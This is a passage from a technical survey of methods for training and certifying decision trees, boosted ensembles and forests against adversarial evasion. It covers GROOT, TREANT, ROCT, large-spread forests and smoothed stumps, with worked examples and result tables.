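Some trees choose splits by information gain, a measure similar to Gini impurity. A split is uninformative when it sends the same share of each class to the left. Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker who moves a row lowers the gain if the move brings the two classes' shares closer together. Their algorithm therefore looks for the arrangement of rows that makes the shares as equal as possible.

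XGBoost needs a different approach. It fits each new tree to the errors of the trees before it, and each row i has its own pair of numbers, the first and second derivatives gᵢ and hᵢ of the loss with respect to the current prediction. With G and H for the sums of these numbers on the left side (L), on the right side (R) or over all rows at the node, the score is

S = ½ · [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ) ] − γ

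where λ and γ are constants that discourage complicated trees. Because the rows have different values of g and h, it matters which ones move as well as how many. Chen and colleagues compute the score for only four arrangements and keep the lowest:

1. No row moves.
2. All the ambiguous rows go left.
3. All of them go right.
4. Every ambiguous row switches sides.

This approximation takes little more time than ordinary XGBoost training, but the attacker's best move may be an arrangement other than the four it checks. Suppose a split has two benign rows on its left and three on its right, along with five malicious rows that are normally on the right but can all cross to the left. The highest Gini impurity among the four arrangements is 0.375. If exactly two malicious rows cross, however, each side has as many malicious rows as benign ones, and the impurity is 0.5. Under attack, the split is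 then no better than not splitting, but the approximation rates it as highly as split A.

Chen and colleagues measured how far an attacker has to move a correctly classified row before the prediction changes. The next table shows the average L∞ distance, first for ordinary training and then for robust training, computed with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact solver on features scaled from 0 to 1. Cod-rna is a genetics dataset, and ijcnn1 comes from a machine-learning competition.

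| Model and dataset | Training ε | Accuracy, no attack | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 0.3 | 94.2 → 94.8% | 0.173 → 0.463 |
| Single tree, diabetes | 0.2 | 74.7 → 68.8% | 0.060 → 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 0.2 | 92.9 → 98.6% | 0.096 → 0.358 |
| XGBoost, breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4 → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| XGBoost, diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3 → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
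| XGBoost, cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5 → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| XGBoost, ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0 → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |

The required distance grows in every case, and for single trees it roughly triples. Some of the changes in accuracy are too small to interpret, such as the rise on ionosphere, which is four rows out of 70. The results for XGBoost on the two larger datasets are much weaker. On cod-rna, robust training lowers accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and the average distance required for an attack is still only about a quarter of the ε used in training, so training with a given ε evidently doesn't make a model safe at that ε.

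### GROOT: the worst case from a formula

Gini impurity depends only on how many rows of each class are on each side of the split, so it doesn't matter which of the ambiguous rows move. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, used this to find the worst case directly, without searching through arrangements. They called their algorithm GROOT, for "growing robust trees".

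Suppose only malicious rows move. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of benign rows on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the numbers of malicious rows that must stay there, and I₁ the number that can go either way. The impurity is highest when the number of movable rows on the left is

x = ( L₀ · (R₁ + I₁) − L₁ · R₀ ) / ( L₀ + R₀ )

At this value of x, the ratio of malicious to benign rows is the same on both sides, so the split gives no information about the class. If x is above I₁ or below zero, the attacker uses the nearest limit, I₁ or zero. If x is a fraction, GROOT checks the whole numbers just above and below it.

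For split A, the formula gives x = 5 · (2 + 3) / 5 = 5. Only three rows can move, so all three do, and the impurity is 0.375 as before. For the split where the four-way approximation failed, the formula gives x = 2 · 5 / 5 = 2, which produces the damaging arrangement. When both classes can move, a line of arrangements is equally bad, and GROOT uses the one that moves the fewest rows.

Each evaluation takes the same short time no matter how many rows are ambiguous. GROOT also tries more thresholds than an ordinary algorithm. With ε = 0.2, a row at 3.3 produces candidates at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the row can cross only thresholds between 3.1 and 3.5. After choosing a split, GROOT randomly assigns the ambiguous rows to the two sides in the worst-case proportions, then continues on each side.

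The user sets a limit for each feature. A feature can be fixed, free to take any value, free to move in only one direction, or limited to different distances up and down. These limits are similar to the cost-based limits for Twitter spam in the previous section. The user also states which classes have rows that can move. Another setting, ρ, is the share of attackers expected to try evasion. At ρ = 0 training ignores evasion, and at ρ = 1 it treats every row within reach of the threshold as movable.

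### TREANT: an attacker who sees the finished tree

Scoring each split by its worst case can become inaccurate as the tree grows. The algorithm assigns an attacked row to whichever side does more damage at the time, then builds the next splits on that assignment. The real attacker sees the whole tree, and the later splits may have made the other side the better choice.

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with seven rows labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of squared errors, and the first split sends the first three rows left and the other four right. An attacker can move only the row labelled 0 to the other side of the split.

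| Step | Leaf predictions | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 left, 2 right | 5.00 |
| Split trained for the worst case | −1.5 left, 1.6 right | 3.70 |
| Second split added on the right | −1.5 left; 1 and 2 right | 3.75 |
| The same split with a constraint | −1.5 left; 1.5 and 2 right | 3.00 |

In the second step, training assumes that the attacker pushes the row labelled 0 to the right, where its error is 1.6² = 2.56. The third step splits the right side again, and the row falls into a leaf that predicts 1. If the row stayed there, its error would be only 1 and the total loss would be 2.5. But the attacker can leave the row in its original position on the left, where its error is 1.5² = 2.25. The extra split was meant to improve the tree but makes it slightly worse.

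TREANT prevents this by enforcing a property that Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. When the algorithm assigns an attacked row to one side, it records two constraints. The row's loss on that side must not fall below a certain value, and its loss on the other side must not rise above it. Here the value is 2.25, so the leaf must predict at least 1.5, and the loss falls to 3. The attacker has no reason to change the attack, so the assumption made at the first split remains correct.

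TREANT also avoids the four-way approximation. It sorts the rows into those that always go left, those that always go right and those that depend on the attacker. For predictions a on the left and b on the right, it minimises

loss of the left rows at a + loss of the right rows at b + the sum, over the uncertain rows, of the larger of their losses at a and at b

For common loss functions this expression is convex, so a numerical solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The solver finds the best predictions and the worst attack together.

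The attacker in TREANT has a list of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the range of values to which it applies, the change it allows and its cost. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, for instance, one rule lets the attacker lower September's bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars if the bill is between 20,000 and 500,000. Applying this rule costs 10 units, and the budgets in the experiments run from 10 to 60. Unlike a single ε, such rules can describe changes that go in only one direction and changes that are possible only for some rows.

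Vos and Verwer ran the first head-to-head test of these methods as single trees in their 2020 study. They trained trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and let the attacker change every feature of every row, benign or malicious, by up to 0.1. A single tree can be checked exactly, so these robust accuracies are also certified accuracies. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of a model that always predicts the larger class.

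| Dataset | Larger class | Ordinary tree | Chen and colleagues | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 63% | 34.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 64% | 71.2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Parkinson's | 75% | 17.4% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Diabetes | 65% | 72.0% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Wine | 63% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 68.1% | 67.0% |
| Sonar | 53% | 4.9% | 33.6% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
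| Average of all 14 | | 55.9% | 74.9% | 76.9% | 76.6% |

All three robust methods are far better than ordinary training on average, and the differences between them are small. On wine, GROOT improves on the ordinary tree by 18 points, but it needs 13 of those just to match a model that ignores its input. On sonar, no method matches such a model.

The result for diabetes probably reflects the scale of the features. When Chen and colleagues scaled them to between 0 and 1, an average change of 0.060 fooled an ordinary tree, yet in Vos and Verwer's test the ordinary tree withstands changes of 0.1 almost as well as the robust ones. Vos and Verwer do not mention scaling. If they used the raw values, the attacker could change a patient's age by only a tenth of a year.

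Training speeds differ much more than accuracies. GROOT trained in seconds, on average about a hundred times faster than TREANT, and the four-way approximation was about as fast as GROOT. The accuracy comparison may have put TREANT at a disadvantage, because Vos and Verwer had to express a simple distance limit as TREANT rules and modify the program so that it used each rule only once per feature.

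### How far greedy trees fall short of the best tree

All the methods so far choose one split at a time, which can fail completely if no single split is useful on its own. Suppose the benign rows form two clusters, at the lower left and upper right of a square, and the malicious rows occupy the other two corners. A single split through the middle leaves an even mixture on both sides, although two levels of splits separate the clusters perfectly. Vos and Verwer show that both GROOT and TREANT fail on such data in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2022). Their alternative, ROCT, optimises all the splits and leaf labels at once.

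The worst-case objective normally has the attacker's problem inside the defender's. For a tree whose loss is the number of errors, Vos and Verwer prove that one minimisation is enough, because the leaves within a row's reach determine whether an attack succeeds. The task is to

minimise e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n

where eᵢ is 1 if row i can reach a leaf with the wrong label and 0 otherwise. The program has further variables for the feature and threshold at each node, the label of each leaf, and whether each row can go left or right at each node. Unlike in an ordinary tree, a row can go both ways at the same node.

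Vos and Verwer illustrate this with three rows, A = (0.2, 0.2), B = (0.5, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.3), where A belongs to one class, B and C belong to the other, and each feature can change by up to ε = 0.2. Suppose a tree splits the first feature at 0.5 and labels the left leaf with A's class. A's first feature can rise only to 0.4 and C's can fall only to 0.6, so A always goes left and C always goes right. B's can range from 0.3 to 0.7, so B can go either way, and it counts as an error because the left leaf has the wrong label for it. No other single split does better. Splitting the left side again, at 0.5 on the second feature, gets all three rows right, because A stays at or below 0.4 on that feature and B stays at or above 0.6.

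Solvers can treat the problem either as a mixed-integer linear program, the type of problem Kantchelian and colleagues used to find attacks, or as maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT problem has one list of logical statements that must all hold and another list of which as many as possible should hold. Here, the second list has the statement "row i is not an error" for each row. Both kinds of solver can take exponential time. The mixed-integer solver can start from a GROOT tree and improve on it, and some solvers can stop early and return the best tree so far.

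Even the best tree may make many errors, and Vos and Verwer calculate how many are unavoidable for any model. If two rows of different classes can both be moved to the same point, no classifier can be right about both under attack. Under an L∞ budget of ε, this happens when the rows differ by at most 2ε on every feature. Their method finds the largest set of such pairs that uses no row twice, and any model must make at least one error for each pair in the set. If 100 rows contain 20 such separate pairs, no model can have a robust accuracy above 80% on those rows. Finding the largest set is a standard matching problem with fast algorithms.

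The bound shows whether a budget allows a meaningful test. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is still 100% on cylinder-bands, a printing-industry dataset. On blood-transfusion, a dataset of blood donors, it falls to the accuracy of always predicting the larger class, so comparing defences at that budget would be pointless. Vos and Verwer used the bound to choose three informative budgets for each of eight datasets, and gave each method 30 minutes per tree.

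| Method | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 38.8% |
| TREANT | 69.2% |
| GROOT | 72.6% |
| ROCT, mixed-integer solver starting from GROOT | 73.5% |

ROCT's mean is less than one percentage point above GROOT's, and each mean has a standard error of about 1.5 points. TREANT's mean is low partly because it sometimes ran out of time, and Vos and Verwer then substituted a model that predicts the same class for every row.

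GROOT was compared directly with trees that a solver proved optimal on the training data. In most cases its robust accuracy was within 5% of the optimum, and at worst it was about 87% of the optimum. The clusters on which greedy methods fail therefore seem to be rare in these datasets. But the solver could prove optimality only up to depth 2 on most datasets, and up to depth 4 on a few. Greedy errors accumulate as a tree grows, so deeper GROOT trees may be further from the optimum than these results suggest.

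### Rows that are already lost

Two later methods correct some of the greedy errors in deeper trees without an exponential search. Suppose GROOT has assigned five rows to a leaf. Two are benign and can reach no other leaf, and three are malicious rows that the attacker has supposedly moved there. The majority label is malicious, so the tree misclassifies both benign rows. But if the three malicious rows can also reach a neighbouring leaf that holds ten benign rows and is labelled benign, the attacker can fool the tree on all three, whatever the first leaf predicts. Relabelling the first leaf as benign therefore corrects the two errors on benign rows without adding any errors under attack.

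Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, keep a finished tree's splits and find the best label for every leaf. They draw a line between two rows of different classes whenever both can reach the same leaf, because the tree cannot classify both correctly. They then find the smallest set of rows whose removal leaves no lines, called a minimum vertex cover. In the example, this means removing the three malicious rows instead of twelve benign ones. The tree can classify all the remaining rows correctly, and their classes determine the leaf labels.

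A tree with 20 leaves has more than a million possible combinations of labels. Finding the vertex cover avoids trying them all and takes polynomial time, and relabelling a single tree took seconds. On ten datasets, with ε between 0.005 and 0.1, relabelling raised average robust accuracy for every type of model tested and improved GROOT's models by up to 20%. Vos and Verwer also tried using the number of unavoidable errors to choose each split during training, but this took more than an hour on 2,000 rows of the wine data.

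Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, found a faster way to take lost rows into account during training. Their algorithm keeps a count of the wrongly labelled leaves each row can reach. When choosing how to split a leaf, it ignores any row that can already reach a wrong label elsewhere in the tree, because that row is an error regardless of the split.

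For the other rows, it tries the four ways of labelling the two new leaves and counts the errors under attack. On the ten web addresses, the best labelling gives three errors for split A and two for split B, so the algorithm picks B. Updating the counts from one threshold to the next takes constant time, and the whole search takes about n log n steps for n rows, as in ordinary training. The algorithm makes a split only if the total number of errors under attack falls, so adding leaves can never make the tree less robust on its training rows. Guo and colleagues found that adding leaves sometimes did make the tree less robust on those rows with GROOT and the method of Chen and colleagues.

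Guo and colleagues also prove that worst-case Gini impurity, added up over the leaves, corresponds to a lower bound on the tree's squared loss under attack, because it counts each row in only one leaf while the attacker can choose any leaf within reach. They therefore call GROOT "unprovable" and their own method "provably robust". These terms describe what the algorithm minimises and do not guarantee that a prediction on a new row is safe.

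The method is still greedy. If the four clusters described above were equal in size, it would stop at the root, because no first split would reduce the number of errors.

In 2022, Guo and colleagues compared the single-tree methods on 18 datasets. They scaled features to the range −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.1 in the next table corresponds to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. TREANT and ROCT trees had a maximum depth of 4, while the others had no depth limit.

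| Dataset (ε) | Larger class | Ordinary | Chen and colleagues | GROOT | TREANT | ROCT | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (0.2) | 64% | 31.0% | 70.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 65% | 25.0% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 83.3% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 65% | 63.3% | 57.0% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% |
| Banknotes (0.1) | 56% | 63.3% | 46.9% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
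| Wine (0.05) | 63% | 35.2% | 40.3% | 63.7% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 63.6% |

(The ordinary tree has the same mean and standard deviation, to four decimal places, on diabetes and banknotes. One of the two entries is probably a copying error.)

Averaged over all 18 datasets, the new method has a robust accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 72.3% for GROOT. Most of that difference comes from the nine image datasets, where the averages are 83.0% and 74.5%. On the other nine, the averages are 73.1% and 70.1%, and about three quarters of that gap comes from two datasets, banknotes and a set of Japanese vowel recordings. So on ordinary tables the new method is usually about as good as GROOT and occasionally much better.

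Its training time is also similar to GROOT's. TREANT finished within 12 hours on only five of the 18 datasets. ROCT, which stopped at a 30-minute time limit, did badly on some of the larger datasets. On spambase, a table of 4,601 emails, it scored 48.1% at ε = 0.05, against 72.3% for GROOT and 74.0% for the new method. ROCT's solver started from a GROOT tree, so the time limit alone doesn't explain the difference. The depth limit may have contributed.

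On wine and diabetes, the best trees in this comparison are at most two points better than always predicting the larger class. It is unclear whether this is due to the trees or the budgets, because Guo and colleagues took their values of ε from earlier studies and did not report the upper bound that the matching method would give.

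## How can forests and boosted trees be hardened, and can the result be proved?

A forest or a boosted model may combine hundreds of trees, and an attacker only needs to change their combined output. Hardening each tree separately therefore doesn't show how robust the ensemble is. Some defences retrain the whole ensemble on altered rows and test it with attacks. Others restrict how the trees are built so that a tester can calculate the worst case or a bound on it.

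### Retraining on altered rows

Boosting adds trees one at a time, so a defender can attack the model between one tree and the next. Kantchelian and colleagues call this adversarial boosting. Each round has four steps:

1. Attack the current ensemble from every training row, changing at most a fixed number of features.
2. Add the altered rows, with their correct labels, to the original data.
3. Fit the next tree to the combined data.
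4. Discard the altered rows and make new ones against the enlarged ensemble.

They tested the method on 11,876 images of handwritten 2s and 6s, with each of the 784 pixels as a feature. A thousand rounds required more than 11 million attacks, far too many for their exact solver, so they used a greedy search that repeatedly changes whichever pixel lowers the score most. To find that pixel, the search goes through each tree once and follows only the branches that the image can reach with at most one pixel changed.

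The hardened model made four errors on 1,990 test images and the ordinary one made five, so the defence did not reduce accuracy, although the trees needed six levels instead of four. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool the hardened model than to fool any of the seven other models in the study. But the hardened model was easier to fool than the ordinary one when Kantchelian and colleagues measured the changes by L1, L2 or L∞ distance. The training attacks could change only 28 pixels, but by any amount, so they probably exposed the model to few small changes.

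Even the gain in the number of pixels is not proved. The exact solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so the study reports the smallest evasion the solver found within an hour, and smaller ones may exist.

Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simpler form of retraining in 2026. They ran Square Attack once against the finished model, with the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They then added altered rows equal to 25% of the training data and retrained the model. The table shows the Robustness Index, which is the average accuracy over budgets up to 0.3, under a new run of Square Attack.

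| Model and dataset | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 | +0.383 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.049 |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | about 0.30 | about 0.37 | +0.075 |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.184 | 0.340 | +0.156 |

XGBoost on phishing data gains the most robustness, and its clean accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The random forest on the same data becomes less robust. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that a budget of 0.3 is too aggressive for a model that is already fairly robust, and that defenders should tune the training budget to the model. This is plausible because every altered row comes from an attack at the largest budget, while the index also counts accuracy at all the smaller ones. Training on large changes may have reduced the forest's accuracy under small ones.

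The experiment does not show this, because it used only one training budget. The 0.049 loss is also small for a single run. About half of it could be run-to-run variation, since the same forest scored 0.793 in the study's main comparison and 0.769 here before retraining. XGBoost's gain is far too large to come from such variation.

A model with a higher index is not necessarily safe at the budget used in training. On UNSW-NB15, the retrained forest classifies 32% of rows correctly at a budget of 0.167, compared with close to zero for the original forest. At a budget of 0.3, the retrained forest classifies only 7% correctly.

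A defender could also switch to a different tree of similar accuracy, though this helps only while the attacker is still targeting the original tree. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines the trees that perform nearly as well as the best one, known as a Rashomon set. The experiments used the algorithm of Kantchelian and colleagues to attack the best tree, then tested the altered rows on the others. Trees whose predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree tended to resist better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets.

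### Boosting against the worst case

Another approach is to build an ensemble from robust trees. With TREANT, Calzavara and colleagues improved AUC against their strongest attacker by about 10% to 20% over earlier defences on three datasets. But the best attack on one tree may not work on another, so training each tree against its own worst case may prepare the ensemble for attacks that can't happen.

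Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train each new tree for the worst case of the whole ensemble. They begin with stumps, trees with a single split. Suppose a phishing detector adds the outputs of four stumps and flags an address if the total is positive. A phishing address has x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.30, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1.

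| Stump | Output | Now | Lowest within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 if x₁ ≥ 0.45, otherwise −1 | +2 | −1 |
| B | −1 if x₁ ≥ 0.55, otherwise +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 if x₂ ≥ 0.35, otherwise +1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | +2 if x₂ ≥ 0.15, otherwise −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | | +6 | −1 |

The lowest outputs add up to −1, which suggests that the attacker can escape. But stump A gives −1 only when x₁ is below 0.45, and stump B gives −1 only when x₁ is at least 0.55. The exact method therefore considers all the stumps on one feature together:

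- For x₁, stumps A and B together give 0 below 0.45, +3 between 0.45 and 0.55, and +1 above that. The lowest value is 0.
- For x₂, stumps C and D together give +3 below 0.35 and +1 above that. The lowest value is +1.

Under an L∞ budget, changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can change, so the attacker can choose the worst value of each feature separately. The lowest possible total is 0 + 1 = 1, which is still positive, and this proves that the address is safe. For an ensemble of T stumps, the calculation takes about T log T steps per row, mostly to sort thresholds.

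Deeper trees use several features at once, so this separation no longer works. For them, Andriushchenko and Hein use the simpler sum of the lowest output that the row can reach in each tree. If the sum is positive, the row is safe; otherwise, as with the −1 above, it may or may not be safe.

Training uses the same calculations. For each possible feature and threshold, the algorithm finds the two outputs that minimise the ensemble's worst-case loss over the training rows, or an upper bound on that loss for deeper trees. This problem is convex, as in TREANT. After growing a tree, the algorithm prunes it where necessary so that adding it lowers the bound. With n training rows, training time grows as n², compared with n log n for XGBoost, so doubling the number of rows makes training take about four times as long.

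The next table shows clean accuracy and then robust accuracy for boosted trees of depth 4 on three non-image datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The exact solver computed the robust figures, so they are also certified accuracies. The column for Chen and colleagues gives results for their robust boosting method, which approximates the worst case of each split.

| Dataset (ε) | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
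|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 99.3 / 19.0% | 100 / 73.0% | 99.3 / 86.9% | 99.3 / 93.4% |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 77.3 / 44.8% | 73.4 / 53.2% | 77.9 / 59.7% | 72.7 / 64.3% |
| Cod-rna (0.025) | 96.6 / 62.4% | 89.1 / 75.2% | 89.8 / 75.8% | 93.1 / 78.7% |

The new method also has the highest robust accuracy on all five of the study's two-class image datasets. The result on diabetes is less useful than it looks, because always predicting the larger class is right about 65% of the time. Stumps do better on diabetes, reaching 68.2% when trained on the exact worst case and 69.5% when trained by Chen and colleagues' method.

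The simple sum is a much tighter bound for models trained with it than for ordinary models. On cod-rna, it certifies 52.9% of rows for the ordinary ensemble, although 62.4% are safe. For the robust ensemble, it certifies 78.6% of rows, and 78.7% are safe. Training on the bound apparently favours trees for which the bound is accurate, so a defender can check the finished model without the slow solver.

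Adversarial training may do worse here because it used a random search that moves features to the edges of the budget, which can miss the worst point. For neural networks, adversarial training often works better than training on a provable bound, but Andriushchenko and Hein argue that the bound for trees is so tight, and takes so little compute, that there is little reason to train on attacks instead.

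The trained models also differ in where their thresholds lie. Most pixels in the digit images are close to 0 or 1. The ordinary and adversarially trained ensembles often have thresholds right next to those values, so a tiny change to a pixel can cross them, while nearly all of the robust ensemble's thresholds are between 0.3 and 0.7. Badly placed thresholds might also explain XGBoost's weakness on the phishing data. Square Attack can move a yes/no feature there by at most 0.15, which cannot cross a threshold at 0.5 but can cross one close to 0 or 1.

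### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

The sum of worst cases can be wrong because different trees may split the same feature at nearby values. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, train forests in which this cannot happen. If the attacker can change a row by at most k, they require that

|v − v′| > 2k

for any two thresholds v and v′ that different trees place on the same feature. They call such a forest large-spread. An attacker can move a feature from x − k to x + k, a range of 2k, so no feature can cross the thresholds of two different trees.

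The two loan trees used earlier to explain exact checking violate this condition. Their thresholds are $9,900 and $10,200, but they would have to be more than $2,000 apart because the applicant can change the amount by $1,000.

In a large-spread forest, the smallest attacks on different trees change different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. The forest has an odd number of trees and decides by majority vote. To check a correctly classified row, the verifier does the following:

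1. For each tree, find the smallest change that produces a wrong vote, and ignore the tree if this exceeds k.
2. If the remaining trees are not a majority, certify the row.
3. Otherwise, combine the smallest changes until they affect a majority of the trees, and certify the row if the combined change exceeds k.

Suppose a forest has five trees and the attacker's budget k is 0.04. The attacker can fool three of the trees by changing a different feature for each, by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The combined change measures 0.03 under L∞, about 0.037 under L2 and 0.06 under L1, so the row is safe under L1 but not under L2 or L∞.

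This check is exact and runs in time roughly proportional to the number of nodes in the forest. For forests in general, the problem is NP-complete.

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread forests. In the study's datasets, any two trees from an ordinary forest had thresholds on the same feature that were too close. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train up to six times as many trees as they need, choose one at random, and repeatedly add the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, the algorithm lowers the smaller and raises the larger by a random amount, repeating this until no conflicts remain. If that takes too many rounds, it discards the new tree. For large forests, it can first divide the features into groups and train a smaller forest on each group.

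Two of the test datasets concern security. REWEMA contains 6,271 files for malware detection, and Webspam contains 350,000 web pages. Each cell shows the figure for an ordinary forest, then for a large-spread forest, under an L∞ budget.

| Dataset and forest size | k | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REWEMA, 25 trees | 0.015 | 88 → 88% | 83 → 85% |
| REWEMA, 101 trees | 0.005 | 98 → 89% | 88 → 89% |
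| REWEMA, 101 trees | 0.015 | 98 → 88% | 78 → 88% |
| Webspam, 25 trees | 0.0006 | 90 → 89% | 78 → 85% |
| Webspam, 101 trees | 0.0002 | 94 → 91% | 88 → 90% |
| Webspam, 101 trees | 0.0006 | 94 → 85% | 81 → 82% |

The small forests lose almost no accuracy, but the large ones lose 3 to 10 percentage points. On REWEMA, an ordinary forest's accuracy rises from 88% to 98% as it grows from 25 to 101 trees, but a large-spread forest loses nearly all of that improvement. On Webspam at k = 0.0006, the large-spread forest with 25 trees is both more accurate and more robust than the one with 101.

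Larger forests do worse because each feature has limited room for thresholds. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and k is 0.1, at most five trees can use it. Calzavara and colleagues found that ordinary Webspam forests relied partly on features whose values are mostly near zero, so their useful thresholds are close together. The large-spread forests relied more on features with widely scattered values, which made them harder to attack but less accurate.

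Large-spread forests are much faster to verify than ordinary ones. On images of the digits 2 and 6, checking a large-spread forest of 101 trees on the whole test set took 129 seconds. An existing verifier called SILVA took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and could not decide 190 images within limits of one minute and 64 GB of memory per image. With a ten-minute limit, 166 were still undecided. Training a large-spread forest can be slow, however, and took up to 31 minutes on Webspam.

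### Smoothing an ensemble of stumps

The exact method for stumps relies on the budget being L∞. Under L1 or L2, changing one feature leaves the attacker less budget for the others, so the features can't be treated separately. Calzavara and colleagues note that exact verification for such norms is NP-complete even for stumps.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, avoid this problem by changing the model's prediction rule. Their smoothed model considers what the original ensemble would predict if random noise were added to the row, and chooses the more probable class. If that class has probability p, no change smaller than R can alter the prediction, where

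R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) for L2, with normal noise of standard deviation σ

R = 2λ · (p − ½) for L1, with uniform noise between −λ and λ

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The radius grows with p because a prediction that survives most of the noise is unlikely to be near a boundary.

For most models, the only practical way to find p is to test many noisy copies of a row, often 100,000. This gives an estimate, so the certificate holds only with high probability. For stumps, Horváth and colleagues calculate p directly. They combine all the stumps on each feature, find the probability of each possible output, and then add the features' outputs one at a time, tracking the distribution of the total. To keep this manageable, they round each stump's outputs to a grid of about 100 values.

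Take the four stumps of the phishing example again, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature.

| Feature and range | Probability | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.45 | 31% | 0 |
| x₁ from 0.45 to 0.55 | 38% | +3 |
| x₁ above 0.55 | 31% | +1 |
| x₂ below 0.15 | 7% | −1 |
| x₂ from 0.15 to 0.35 | 62% | +3 |
| x₂ above 0.35 | 31% | +1 |

The total is positive unless x₂ falls below 0.15 and x₁ falls outside its middle range. This happens about 4% of the time, so p is about 96%, and the certified L2 radius is 0.1 × 1.74, or about 0.17.

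The original ensemble is less robust than this. Moving the address only about 0.16, to just below x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.15, lowers its total to −1. The smoothed model still flags the address there, because most noisy copies of it have a positive total. The certificate therefore applies only to the smoothed model, and a company that wants the protection has to use that model for its decisions.

The stumps also have to be trained for noise. When choosing a threshold, Horváth and colleagues split each training row's weight between the two sides according to the probability that noise puts the row on each side. On breast cancer data with a noise level of 1, a smoothed ensemble trained this way classified every test row correctly, compared with 26.3% for one trained on clean data. Boosting then adds stumps that improve the predictions at the radius the defender wants to certify.

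With boosting, the method certified 83.9% of breast cancer rows at an L1 radius of 1.0 and 82.5% at an L2 radius of 0.7. An earlier method, which bounds the largest effect of a change without smoothing, certified 64.2% and 60.6% at the same radii. On diabetes, at an L1 radius of 0.05, the boosted method certified 72.1% of rows and the earlier one 68.2%. Certifying 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps takes about 1.2 seconds.

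The method can also cover numerical and categorical features in the same certificate, which matters because most real tables contain both. Noise makes little sense for a category such as marital status, so Horváth and colleagues don't add it to categorical features. Instead, they calculate how far changing each categorical feature could shift the total, assume that the attacker makes the most damaging changes, and check whether the numerical certificate still holds.

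They tested this on the Adult income data and a credit dataset. The table shows balanced certified accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight.

| Dataset and categories changed | No numerical change | L2 radius 0.25 | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 77.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| Adult, one | 66.0% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Adult, two | 51.4% | 46.2% | 37.5% | 21.5% |
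| Credit, none | 74.1% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| Credit, one | 52.7% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |

A model that gives every row the same answer scores 50% on this measure under any attack. On Adult, the certificates are still useful when the attacker changes one category and makes small numerical changes. On the credit data, changing a single category brings the score close to 50%. Horváth and colleagues point out that, at larger radii, models with categorical features are more robust than purely numerical ones even when the attacker changes two categories, but both models score below 50% in those comparisons.

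### What each guarantee covers

The next table compares the guarantees. The budgets and accuracy changes come from the non-image datasets, and the changes are relative to an ordinary model of the same type.

| Defence | Changes covered | Budgets tested | Models | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted stumps, exact | L∞ | 0.025 to 0.3 | Any number of stumps | −2 to −7 points |
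| Boosted trees, bound | L∞ | 0.025 to 0.3 | Depth 4 in these tests | 0 to −5 points |
| Large-spread forest | L∞, L1 or L2 | 0.0002 to 0.015 | 25 or 101 trees | 0 to −10 points |
| Smoothed stumps | L1 or L2, plus a number of categories | 0.05 to 1.0 (L1), 0.05 to 1.5 (L2) | Stumps only | +1 to +5 points |

The gains in clean accuracy for smoothed stumps come from two small datasets, breast cancer and diabetes, and may not carry over to others.

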